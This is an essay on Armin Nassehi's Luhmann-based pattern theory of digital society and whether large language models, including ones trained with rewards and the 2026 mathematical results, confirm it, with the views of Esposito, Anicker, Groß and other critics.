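# Armin Nassehi on ChatGPT and large language models

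## Nassehi's theory of digital society before ChatGPT, 2019 to 2022

Armin Nassehi, born in 1960, is a professor of sociology at LMU Munich who works in the tradition of Niklas Luhmann, the German systems theorist who held that society consists of communication, not people. He co-edits *Kursbuch*, a German quarterly of essays.

More than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Nassehi (2019) offered a theory in *Muster* of why digital technology took hold. He argues mainly that it succeeds because modern society already has regularities that data can reveal. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, write by drawing on regularities in existing text, so the theory has some relevance to them, although Nassehi illustrated it with shopping and marriage.

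### What problem does digitalization solve?

In *Patterns*, the English edition of the book, Nassehi (2024) asks what problem digitalization solves. In systems theory, this is the reference problem (*Bezugsproblem*), the problem that a social arrangement or technology can be understood as solving. Most scholars who write about digitalization instead take the technology as given and ask how it affects jobs, privacy or power.

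Nassehi's method is functionalist, and he writes it as y = f(x). He wants to hold neither the problem nor the solution constant, because we learn what the problem was partly by looking at what came to count as its solution. A cruder functionalism starts from a fixed list of problems and looks for whatever solves them. By "solution" Nassehi means only that the technology connects with what is already there and that things can carry on, even if nobody is better off.

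Nassehi's example is radio. Broadcasting needed potential listeners, a centralised state, a stock of things to say and millions of people with a reason to buy a receiver. The conditions that made an audience likely existed before the technology, though the audience itself did not. Nassehi similarly argues that something about modern society must have suited it to digital technology before anyone built computers. He then goes much further and claims that modern society has always been digital.

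*Die Gesellschaft in digital erzeugten Daten verdoppelt* (Philipps 2020), a review of the book, quotes Nassehi's definition of the digital as the duplication of the world in the form of data, together with the technical means to relate those data to one another and translate the result back into an answer to a particular question. This definition doesn't require a computer, so a clerk working with a ledger and a census return would meet it.

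### A society both complex and regular

Nassehi answers his own question by pointing to society, which is complex and, more important for his argument, regular. *Theorie der digitalen Gesellschaft* (Dittmar and Kirschsieper, 2020) summarises his argument that in a society of estates, everyone could see who ranked above whom, whatever their own position. Modern society has split into an economy, a legal system, a science, a politics and so on, each with its own point of view, and no one arranges the whole. A scientist, for example, considers whether a book's argument holds, while a bookseller considers its price. Regularities persist despite this complexity, but they are too many and too entangled to see with the naked eye.

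Nassehi dates the first "discovery" of society to the public statistics of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when the new nation states began to count their populations to work out how much food or how many sewers they would need. In his account, the centralisation of rule led to data processing before there were computers. The second discovery came in the mid-twentieth century, when reformers tried to open institutions such as schools and universities to groups that had been excluded, and met resistance from the social structure. The third is happening now, by digital means. Dittmar and Kirschsieper note a difference he acknowledges between the first and the third: the early statisticians looked for the average person, for state planning, whereas firms with large data sets look for individuals or small groups they can address.

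One of Nassehi's examples is the choice of a partner, which people experience as about the most personal decision they make. Yet if one takes a sample of married couples, turns their characteristics into countable data and checks for correlations, patterns appear that none of the couples were aware of. Shopping is another of his examples. The numerical illustration that follows is invented, not his, and shows how the steps of the definition fit together.

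Suppose a hardware chain has a million customers with loyalty cards, and 20,000 of them, or 2%, move house in a given quarter. An analyst finds that 5,000 customers bought packing tape, white paint and picture hooks within the same fortnight, and that 1,500 of these moved. That is 30%, fifteen times the ordinary rate. The till records are the duplicate of the world; the comparison of baskets with changes of address relates the data to one another; and the decision to send those 5,000 people a voucher for curtains translates the result back into something the chain wanted to know. No customer bought tape in order to announce a move, and no cashier saw more than one basket at a time. (The 3,500 who stayed where they were get the voucher as well.)

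Nassehi thinks such cases may be the strongest empirical proof that a social order exists prior to individual behaviour. He also thinks digital culture makes many people uneasy because they dislike finding out how predictable they are, which he calls humiliating. In *Die Brutalität der Codes*, Lindemann (2020) replies that she does not take it so personally, and that she tries to leave the platforms as little data as possible because she knows how easy she is to predict.

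Heilmann (2020), reviewing the book for a journal of sociological theory, objects that Nassehi treats statistical relationships as if they were already social theory. Heilmann argues that sociological theory begins only with an explanation of why people act as they do, which a correlation does not provide. This seems right, since the hardware chain knows that certain combinations of purchases go with moving house and doesn't need to know why. The modest form of the pattern thesis survives the objection because data can reveal a regularity without explaining it. But the objection does weaken Nassehi's grander description of digitalization as itself "a sociological project".

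### The quarrel over binary codes

The thesis so far is that a complicated society has a lot to calculate. Dittmar and Kirschsieper find this entirely convincing but close to trivial, since anyone with a lot to calculate can make good use of a computer. Nassehi goes further and claims a direct kinship between digital technology and the structure of modern society. He bases this on Luhmann's idea that each of society's subsystems runs on a binary code. The code is payment or non-payment in the economy, true or untrue in science, and legal or illegal in law.

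Nassehi argues that enormous variety can grow on these codes because they are crude. Scientists can dispute every theory and method because they agree that the dispute is about truth. Computers likewise produce endless variety from the simple distinction between 0 and 1. Digital technology therefore solves a problem of order similar to the one that the social codes solve, and a society with a different structure would have had no use for it. Lindemann illustrates the social codes with a sausage. A hungry person wants it because it tastes good, but in the economy it only matters whether that person pays. Stealing the sausage still falls under this code, as non-payment without permission.

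This kinship between the two sorts of code is the weakest part of the book, and reviewers criticize it on several grounds. Dittmar and Kirschsieper point out that the code of science guides scientists, whereas 0 and 1 don't guide programmers, because any software can be built on them. Heilmann adds that the two sorts of code deal with complexity in opposite ways. Once someone has paid, everybody can forget why, which makes money so convenient, but the analyst at the hardware chain keeps the circumstances of each purchase and searches them for connections.

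Lindemann raises the most fundamental objection. She argues that social codes can never be closed in on themselves as technical codes are, because social codes always mean something and technical codes have no meaning. When scientists call a finding true, others can dispute what it means and whether it holds, whereas nobody disputes a bit set to 1. Lindemann thinks Nassehi consistently plays down this difference, without denying it, because his argument would otherwise fail.

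The book contains a partial defence, since Nassehi says that his explanation is functional, not causal. Dittmar and Kirschsieper grant him this when they doubt that the kinship could account for the actual historical spread of computers. The distinction helps somewhat against their doubt, but not against Lindemann's objection that the likeness itself is too thin, whatever kind of explanation is based on it. Dickel (2022), in *Der kybernetische Blick und seine Grenzen*, observes that systems theory more broadly presents itself as especially suited to interpreting digitalization because its concepts come from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and sets out to examine the limits of that claim.

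### Communication and understanding in Luhmann

In Luhmann's theory, meaning belongs with communication, a word he uses in an unusual way. Philipps, who says he never became a systems theorist, recalls being struck as a student that Luhmann explained society as meaningful communication that succeeds, because he had learned to explain it as the sum of many individuals' actions.

For Luhmann, a communication is the unity of information, utterance and understanding. For example, a host says to a guest at eleven in the evening, "It's getting late." The information is the hour, and the utterance is the host's act of saying so to this guest at that moment. Understanding happens when the guest distinguishes the two and so can wonder why the host mentioned the time. The guest's reply, "Shall I call a taxi?", continues the conversation and shows how the guest took the remark.

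Understanding in Luhmann's sense does not require the guest to be right about what the host meant. Perhaps the host only meant that the shops had closed and there would be no more wine. The guest has then misunderstood in the everyday sense but has still understood in Luhmann's, because the guest treated the words as something that somebody said. If a clock had struck eleven instead, the guest would also have learned the time, but there would have been no utterance and so no communication. Luhmann places minds in the environment of society, so what either of them privately thinks is not part of the communication, and only further communication can correct one that went wrong.

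### Learning machines and intelligence

Nassehi finished the manuscript of *Muster* in April 2019. Its opening pages treat artificial intelligence briefly and warily. In the preface, he lists the term among those that scholars adopt uncritically. In the introduction, he says the debate about artificial intelligence will certainly change how people see human intelligence, "which we label 'natural'", and he mentions the question of whom to credit with knowledge when algorithms find things out. He considers such topics side effects of his real subject.

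Two later chapters are about technology itself. The first, on technology that works, includes a section on the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its written answers from a person's. The second, "Learning Technology", has two section headings phrased as questions, "Abductive machines?" and "Distributed intelligence?". Abduction is the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's word for inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Another section, "Experiencing and acting machines", borrows a distinction from Luhmann, who speaks of action when observers attribute an event to a system and of experience when they attribute it to the world around that system. By this definition, whether a machine acts depends on how others attribute what happens, not on the machine's internal workings. The last section discusses artificial intelligence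 alongside "bodily, and incomplete intelligence".

Also in 2019, Nassehi and Peter Felixberger edited *Unglaubliche Intelligenzen* ("unbelievable intelligences"), an issue of the journal Kursbuch that includes Nassehi's essay "Die Atkins-Unschärferelation" (the Atkins uncertainty principle). According to the description on the book-streaming service BookBeat, Nassehi holds that any attempt to formalise intelligence as one unambiguous quantity must go wrong. Instead of focusing on the individual, he sketches settings in which many perspectives together produce intelligent solutions, and asks how a society could create such settings and bring knowledge and ignorance together in them. His argument is about people and institutions, but it suggests he would see a machine's high test score as a measure of one performer rather than of intelligence as he describes it.

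### How a language model predicts the next word

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the model in ChatGPT, two months before Nassehi completed his manuscript. Such a program takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. For simplicity, this table uses whole words and invented figures.

| Next word | "She opened the umbrella because it was …" | "On the beach at noon, she opened the umbrella because it was …" |
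|---|---|---|
| raining | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| hot | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| sunny | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| snowing | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| any other word | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Each column adds up to 1. The five extra words at the start of the second sentence move most of the probability from rain to heat, although the words just before the gap are the same. To write, the program picks a word, usually at random, weighted by these probabilities, then adds it to the text and calculates a new column for the next word.

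The probabilities come from training on a huge body of existing text. At each point, the developers compare the program's prediction with the word that actually follows. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave that word. In the first sentence, the penalty is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30, if the next word is "raining", and −ln 0.04, or about 3.22, if it is "snowing". An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this an immense number of times. For a chatbot, developers usually add further training on examples and ratings of useful answers.

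The program sometimes stores a sentence and reproduces it, but none of this requires it to. More often, it uses regularities in the sentences people have written to produce one that perhaps nobody has written before.

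## What Nassehi says about the text that language models produce, from 2023

Nassehi wrote *Muster* about patterns that analysts find in data, whereas ChatGPT uses patterns to write. It is hard to establish what he thinks of this difference, because searches for essays in *Kursbuch*, columns in its online series *Montagsblock* and newspaper articles found nothing by him on language models, though he may have discussed them there or on the radio. The statements found were about digital technology, AI in general or social change.

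### "As ambivalent as any technology"

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Nassehi wrote a preface to the English edition of his book. He restates the book's aim and doesn't mention ChatGPT. We can infer little from the omission, because the preface has only four short paragraphs and two of them are acknowledgements, but he at least felt no need to tell his new readers that ChatGPT had changed his mind.

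His one statement on AI from these years comes from an April 2024 interview with London Speaker Bureau, an agency that books speakers for events. According to the agency's summary, *Artificial Intelligence, Society and Ethics* (2024), he called AI "as ambivalent as any technology". The interview covered how to define AI, what good and harm it can do, and whether it endangers democracy. Nassehi said that people have always had this discussion about new technologies, citing the splitting of the atom and the invention of television, which critics at first accused of symbolically "flattening" information. He also said that simpler pattern recognition gives AI a very wide range of uses.

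The comparison fits the introduction to *Patterns*, where Nassehi lists printing, the railway, the car, radio and the nuclear bomb among the technologies that succeeded because society was ready for them. He adds that the success of such technologies never simply fulfils their creators' intentions. If so, we should expect people to find both good and bad uses for AI.

But a worry can be old and still be sound, and the precedents are little help in predicting how bad the bad uses will be. People still argue about whether television's critics were right to worry about the quality of public information. The physicists who warned about atomic weapons were right that a single bomb could destroy a city, and governments eventually responded with treaties and inspections.

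The term "pattern recognition" also fits a program that looks for tumours in scans better than it fits one that writes letters. Another topic that London Speaker Bureau mentions, the ethical consequences of "incorrectly programmed technologies", also fits chatbots less well. A chatbot can invent a court ruling without any programming error, because its programmers trained it to produce likely continuations of text.

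Kreuter and Horn (2025) had Nassehi as a guest on *Digdeep Podcast* in December 2025. The episode was about why social changes so often fail to happen despite clear goals and great urgency, although Frauke Kreuter is a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning. Nassehi blamed a collective fatigue with transformation, which he traced to the structures of modern societies rather than to individual failure. He also distinguished organisations, which work through clear lines of control, from societies, which nobody can manage in the same way. He is not known to have applied this distinction to language models, but it clearly applies to them, since a university can forbid chatbots in its examinations while no one can decide how a whole society will write.

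### What a language model recombines

In *Muster*, Nassehi writes about recombination in connection with pictures. Vera Molnar, a Hungarian-born French artist who was already using computers in the late 1950s, digitised her own drawings of squares and other shapes. She then calculated new shapes from them or expanded them with random generators. Nassehi frames his book with two of her works. He calls one of them, *Aleatory Division of 4 Elements* (1959), "almost a parable" of how patterns can emerge when simple elements recombine loosely. One of the book's theses, which he draws from this work, is that simple media generate complex forms.

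In Luhmann's theory, a medium is a stock of loosely connected elements, and a form is a tighter connection between some of them. Words are a medium and a sentence is a form, and speaking the sentence doesn't use up the words. These terms fit language models rather well. Their developers start from forms that people have made, extract regularities from them, and use those regularities to make new forms.

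Most of those older forms were once communication, such as letters, news reports, manuals and quarrels in internet forums. The regularities therefore include much social custom as well as grammar. A model can learn that people don't mention unpaid membership fees in a letter of condolence, or that they explain death differently to a child.

Suppose the secretary of a chess club asks a chatbot for a letter of condolence to the widow of the club's treasurer. The training text may contain no such letter, but it will contain plenty of condolence letters, club newsletters and tributes to people who were good with money, and the program can draw on the regularities of all of them. If it had only three suitable ways to continue at each of twenty points, it could write 3²⁰ different letters, or about 3.5 billion. It can therefore easily produce a letter that nobody has written before, but this kind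 of novelty proves little, since most of those letters would have much the same content.

She may still find the letter meaningful, partly because generations of mourners and their friends established how its phrases are used. The secretary also supplied the treasurer's name and perhaps an anecdote, and judged the draft good enough. More important for a sociologist, she reads the letter as a message to her from the club, whereas the same words in a book of sample letters would not console her.

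### Do the models understand?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models understand in the everyday sense. In Luhmann's narrower sense, the guest who heard "It's getting late" understood simply by taking the words as something the host had said.

A user can type the same remark to a chatbot, which may well reply, "Shall we continue tomorrow?" The chatbot has then responded to the remark as a hint rather than a statement about the time. In conversation, people judge whether they have been understood almost entirely by the next contribution, and by that standard the chatbot has understood in Luhmann's sense. However, Luhmann held that only minds and social systems process meaning, so a strict follower could answer that the user does all the understanding while the program only supplies text.

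Elena Esposito, an Italian sociologist who took her doctorate with Luhmann, had already offered a way to avoid this dispute in a 2017 article. She argued that algorithms had become more useful once their designers stopped trying to reproduce human thought and instead tried to reproduce the ability to communicate. She starts from Luhmann's view that participants in a communication need not share any thoughts. On this view, a communication partner does not need a mind, but it must offer information that the other side could not simply have predicted.

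According to Esposito, algorithms get this from people. A search engine, for example, can rank web pages by the links people have made to them, without understanding the pages. The user learns something from the ranking that nobody had in mind, including the programmers. Esposito calls this artificial communication. A chatbot seems an even clearer case, since it answers in sentences and adjusts them to the user's last remark.

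Esposito has since applied the idea to generative AI. According to the publisher's description of *Kommunikation mit unverständlichen Maschinen* ("communication with incomprehensible machines"), algorithms have become ever more competent partners now that they are no longer designed to reproduce human intelligence. Understanding is now lacking on the human side too, and the description raises the question of how people can control machines they do not understand.

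Nassehi and Esposito both start from Luhmann and focus on what happens between participants rather than inside the machine, which is why Nassehi is interested in attribution in *Muster*. They disagree about the word "intelligence". Esposito thinks it has misdirected the debate and replaces it with "communication". Nassehi kept the word in 2019 but applied it to settings as well as individuals. On his view, one might ask whether a newspaper office becomes more or less intelligent when its editors use a chatbot. Esposito's approach leads less directly to that question.

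Esposito's account explains why talking to a chatbot works as well as it does, but it explains less well what happens when a conversation goes wrong. If the guest asks the host, "Do you want me to leave?", the host has to stand by the answer. If a user asks a chatbot what it meant, the program generates another text, which may contradict the previous one without consequences for the program. The conversation continues, with only the user having to stand by what they said.

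### Who answers for the text?

Much of the dispute about authorship concerns this missing commitment. The philosophers Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2025), in *Communicative AI*, treat language models as an opportunity to question the nature of language. In a 2023 article, they argued that the debate about ChatGPT relies too much on a distinction between appearance and reality. Critics complain that the program only appears to write and that there is no real author behind the text. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reply that the humanities gave up this picture of the author long ago. They draw on Roland Barthes, the French critic who announced "the death of the author" in 1967 and held that a text gets its meaning from its readers.

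This is persuasive about meaning, as in the example of the widow's letter. It is less helpful about responsibility, where Nassehi's interest in attribution seems more useful. If the letter gets her husband's name wrong, the widow will blame the secretary who signed it, wherever the words came from. Courts can assign responsibility in much the same way. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and did not need to determine what the chatbot had understood.

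### Plausible and true

A language model's basic training does not reward sentences for being true. The likely sentence is usually true on subjects that many people write about accurately, but less often on obscure ones. If someone asks when the church in a small village was built, a model without good information may give a wrong year from the right century, in the tone of a guidebook. Developers reduce such errors by training models on tasks with checkable answers and by letting them search for sources, but readers still can't tell from a sentence's fluency whether anyone has checked it.

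*Probabilistische Wirklichkeitsmodelle und soziologische Intelligenz* ("probabilistic models of reality and sociological intelligence"), a sociological article on language models, describes a tension in machine learning as a whole. Machine learning calculates with probabilities, but people want to use it as a technology of cause and effect, like a light switch. The villager who asks for the date of the church wants that kind of reliability. In Luhmann's terms, science has its own procedure for such cases, because its code of true and untrue applies to the claim and not to whoever produced it. Someone has to check the date in the parish records, just as they would if the mayor had supplied it.

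### What an essay still shows

Teachers have a harder problem, because they read an essay to learn something about the student. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 of 100 students know the material, and that 90% of them write a good essay at home, as do 10% of the others. The teacher receives 54 good essays from students who know the material and 4 from students who don't, so 93% of the good essays come from students who know it. Now suppose that chatbots allow 80% of the weaker group to hand in a good essay. That group then produces 32 good essays instead of 4, and the share falls to 63%, hardly better than the 60% that the teacher could have assumed without reading anything.

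The essays may be as good as before, or better, but they have lost most of their value as evidence that a student knows the subject. That value depended on how rarely a student could write a good essay without such knowledge. Questioning each student about the essay for ten minutes would restore much of it, but would take the lecturer nearly seventeen hours.

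## Whether language models confirm the pattern thesis, up to 2026

ChatGPT looks like good news for Nassehi. In 2019 he argued that society is more regular than it appears, and by the end of 2022 a program built on regularities in text could write a passable seminar paper. He is not known to have claimed this as confirmation, but a defender of the pattern thesis could argue as follows:

1. A program can predict the next word well only if people use language in regular ways.
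2. Language models predict the next word well.
3. So people use language in regular ways.

The argument is valid, and its premises are hard to dispute. If people chose each word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, with equal probability, a program could do no better than assign each word a probability of 1/50,000. Its average training penalty would then stay at about 10.8 (ln 50,000), however long it trained. By contrast, an average penalty of 2 means that predicting the next word is about as hard as guessing among seven equally likely words (e² ≈ 7.4).

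But researchers knew long before chatbots that most of an English text is predictable. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, had people guess the next letter of a printed passage. From their guesses he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter, compared with log₂ 27, or about 4.75, for a random string of the 26 letters and the space.

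### Grammar, custom and the problem of herring

The models pick up social custom as well as regular grammar, which would be of little interest to a sociologist on its own. "The judge asked the defendant to …" and "The defendant asked the judge to …" have the same grammar, but "rise" is a likely continuation only of the first.

In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University sent out a statement about a shooting at Michigan State University, urging everyone to "come together as a community". A note at the end credited ChatGPT. Jacobin's *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (2023) calls the statement boilerplate and argues that such systems make ideology visible quantitatively for the first time. Whether or not one calls it ideology, the statement shows that the program had learned how a university expresses grief.

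However, Nassehi's thesis is about modern society, and older societies also left texts with regular patterns. In 2022 researchers led by DeepMind published Ithaca, a program trained on ancient Greek inscriptions. In a test on damaged texts, it restored 62% correctly, against 25% for historians working without it. The program evidently used regularities that trained historians had missed, so hidden patterns are not unique to modern society. This counts against a reply Nassehi might make, that everyone in an older society could see its order.

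The step to the reference problem is even harder to justify, because good predictions can't establish Nassehi's claim that digital technology solves a problem posed by society's complexity and regularity. A herring fleet depends on the shoals returning to the same waters every year, but the problem it solves is how to feed people. Similarly, a chatbot could depend on the regularity of condolence letters while solving a different problem, such as a chess club secretary's lack of time to write one.

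### Anicker: a solution to the problems of digitalization

Fabian Anicker, a German sociologist, proposes such a different problem in *Sozialisierte Maschinen* ("socialized machines", 2023). He starts from the fact that firms and public offices have turned more and more of their affairs into data. This hasn't made the world easier to survey, because nobody can read it all. But where people once simply didn't know things, they can now be blamed for not knowing what was in the database, since the right analysis could have helped them prevent an attack or buy the right shares.

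Human attention thus becomes the bottleneck. A search engine eases it by choosing what people should look at. A more radical remedy is to do without their attention altogether. Anicker suspects that this is the social function of artificial intelligence, which partly frees organisations and other social systems from depending on what people consciously do. On this account, AI solves a problem that earlier digitalization made worse.

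Anicker also explains why it was learning machines that managed this. From the 1960s to the 1990s, most researchers tried to write down the rules of intelligent behaviour, which Anicker compares to a teacher lecturing from the front of the class. This worked for chess, whose rules can be stated completely. It mostly failed outside the laboratory, because no one can spell out everything a competent person knows about applying a rule. Anicker gives the example of trying to teach children to swim by specifying the position of every joint at every moment. Children actually learn from examples and their own failures, and machine learning works similarly. He therefore calls such machines socialized, and says they live parasitically on human practices, which produce the regularities in the data.

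So far this supports the modest version of the pattern thesis. But Anicker criticises Nassehi for describing digitalization as something the structure of modern society had always contained, so that the theory hardly needs to change. He contrasts Nassehi with the sociologist Dirk Baecker, who expects a "next society" so different that the old concepts fail. Anicker thinks Baecker's break is too radical and Nassehi describes no break at all, so both lose sight of digitalization as a process of change.

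The criticism seems fair for language models. The claim that modern society has always been digital doesn't help explain why a machine could write a letter in 2022 but not in 1995, or what happens to a profession when it can. Nassehi could answer that he set out to explain why digital technology persists and left its consequences to others. That is a legitimate choice of topic, but then a new consequence can do little to confirm the theory.

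### Groß: whose regularities are they?

Richard Groß is more doubtful about the link between a model and the world. In *Probabilistische Wirklichkeitsmodelle und soziologische Intelligenz* (2024), which doesn't mention Nassehi, he points out that a model's probabilities describe its data. Nothing inside the model can settle whether they also hold for the world. Marriage, one of Nassehi's own examples, illustrates the problem. People who write about their marriages in internet forums are often having trouble with them, so a model could predict such posts very accurately and still give too gloomy a picture of married life.

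Groß's main example comes from the artist Hito Steyerl, who knew that the image generator Stable Diffusion had been trained on photographs of her. When she asked it for a picture of herself, it produced a recognisable face that looked much older. The data and the program's design were both public, yet nobody could trace why it had aged her. Steyerl's question, "What does mean mean?", plays on "mean" as the average and as having a meaning. For Groß, machine learning turns an uncertain world into texts and images that look definite but could have turned out differently.

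For Nassehi, data reveal an order that already exists, while Groß wants sociologists to show how much in any picture drawn from data could have been different. Groß better explains why language models produce invented court rulings and wrong dates. But even if nobody can guarantee that a model's answers match the facts, a match need not be luck. A program that correctly answers thousands of varied questions about tax law has learned something about tax law, and Nassehi's description fits this case more naturally.

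### What would have counted against the theory?

In the preface to *Muster*, Nassehi writes that digital technology would never have arisen, or would have vanished long ago, had it not suited society. This makes the theory hard to test. Unless we can judge beforehand whether a technology suits society, its spread and its failure are both consistent with the theory.

In her review *Digital Society as Pattern Recognition*, Belyaeva (2026) thinks the book's ideas remain relevant. But she objects that the language of functions can make digitalization look like the only possible and predictable answer to modern complexity, and that it leaves open who gets to profit from society's patterns. Her objection matters for language models because a few companies train the strongest ones on text that millions of other people wrote.

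Evidence could have counted against the modest thesis that data contain usable regularities. The first fluent chatbot might have used hand-written rules, and its success would then have owed more to experts' explicit knowledge than to patterns in data. Or the models might have stopped improving while they still wrote gibberish, however much text their developers added. Neither happened, which supports the thesis.

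The success of language models doesn't favour Nassehi over others who also say that language use is highly regular. Evidence supports one account over another only to the extent that it is more likely if that account is true. As an invented example, language models might have had a 0.9 probability of succeeding if language use is highly regular and a 0.01 probability if it isn't. Their success would then favour regularity by 90 to 1. But a rival account that also implies regular language use would give the same 0.9, so the ratio between it and Nassehi's account would be 1, and the success would favour neither.

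Such rivals are easy to find. *Der Sprachgebrauchsautomat* ("the automaton of language use"), written for teachers and scholars of German, explains GPT without a theory of modernity, as a rather simple statistical procedure on an enormous scale that represents the regularities and patterns of its data. The slides *linguistics wars*, from Nassehi's university, compare ChatGPT with Construction Grammar, a school of linguistics that treats language as a network of learned pairings of form and meaning. The parallels include lossy compression, conformity to conventions and interpretation that depends on context.

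The slides also present the much bolder position of Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist. He argues that language models are themselves linguistic theories, that ChatGPT's success makes them the best-performing ones, and that they refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. Whether or not Piantadosi is right, language models could have provided evidence against Chomsky's view, since he had long denied that statistics of this kind could account for grammar. It is difficult to name any result from language models that would have counted against Nassehi's larger claim about modern society.

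### Training on answers that a program can check

All these accounts concern programs that learn from existing text. Since about 2024, developers have relied increasingly on another kind of training, in which the program attempts a task and a checker marks the result. The checker can compare a number with the known answer, run code against tests or verify a formal proof.

A model might be asked for the smallest number above 1 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, by 3 and by 5. It writes eight attempts, and two reach the correct answer, 31. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. In a somewhat simplified version of a common method, each attempt gets a weight equal to its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for the correct attempts and −0.25 for the others. The method then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in the correct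 attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. It repeats this with a great many problems.

This training rewards the model for reaching the correct mathematical answer, even if nobody has ever written down the reasoning that led to it. The model gets no credit for sounding like a textbook. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a text-predicting model with automatic rewards of this kind, without first showing it worked examples. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt in an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

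Groß wrote that a language model answers a sum with whatever is statistically plausible given its training text. That was a reasonable description of the first ChatGPT, but it doesn't fit a model whose developers have rewarded it for getting sums right. "Recombination" is also too narrow a word for such a model, because checking its answers during training helps determine which combinations it produces.

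Training with rewards still depends on text that people have written. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing. The model has to succeed occasionally before rewards can help, and its initial ability to do so comes from that text.

### Two conjectures fall

Two mathematical results from 2026 cast more doubt on the idea of recombination. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for any positive ε,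 the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this means showing that, for some fixed positive ε, arrangements of ever more points exceed that limit.

The other result is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map has the same non-zero Jacobian determinant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

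Both questions were open, so no existing text contained either solution. Most mathematicians had also expected Erdős to be right, so a program that merely repeated the prevailing opinion would have searched for a proof.

A defender of Nassehi still has a good reply, though Nassehi is not known to have made it himself. Mathematics is itself a body of communication, built up over centuries in papers, definitions and habits of proof that no single person can survey. It may well contain connections between distant fields that nobody has noticed, much as no cashier notices which purchases go with moving house. Tao's remark about brute force fits this reply, because something must have guided the search, and mathematicians' writings are an obvious candidate.

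The reply explains how a model might find a counterexample better than it explains why the counterexample is correct. The determinant of that map is constant in any society, whatever anyone has written about it. The thesis keeps more of its content if we say that these systems use social regularities to search, but that their success depends on mathematical regularities. If the properties of polynomials counted as regularities of society because only communication makes them known, the weather would count too, since meteorologists publish their measurements, and the thesis would fit any successful prediction.

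### Nassehi in 2025 and 2026

The closest Nassehi comes to commenting on these stronger models, or on agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, is a general remark. In *Ich bin ein großer Skeptiker des Konzepts des gesellschaftlichen Zusammenhalts* ("I am a great sceptic about the concept of social cohesion"), a November 2026 interview about science and its public (Menhart, 2026), he said that people are currently inclined to think their own time very special, but that on closer inspection many of today's conflicts and crises have happened before. This fits his comparison of AI to television and the splitting of the atom.

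His older work may be more useful for understanding agents. According to Belyaeva, the chapters on learning technology treat machines as participants in decisions because they select among possibilities under uncertainty. An agent that orders stock for the hardware chain makes such selections whether or not it thinks. Nassehi would have us ask which social processes come to depend on these selections, and how anyone can then be responsible for them.

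In the same interview with Menhart, Nassehi said that scientific findings never simply carry over into other parts of society. Politicians, for instance, care less about the reasons for a finding than about whether it suits them. This suggests a limit to training by reward, although Nassehi doesn't make that connection himself. A program can check the calculation of a determinant because mathematicians agree on what counts as correct. An economist, a judge and a party leader would each score a pension reform differently, and according to Nassehi's theory, modern society has no institution that could decide which score is correct.
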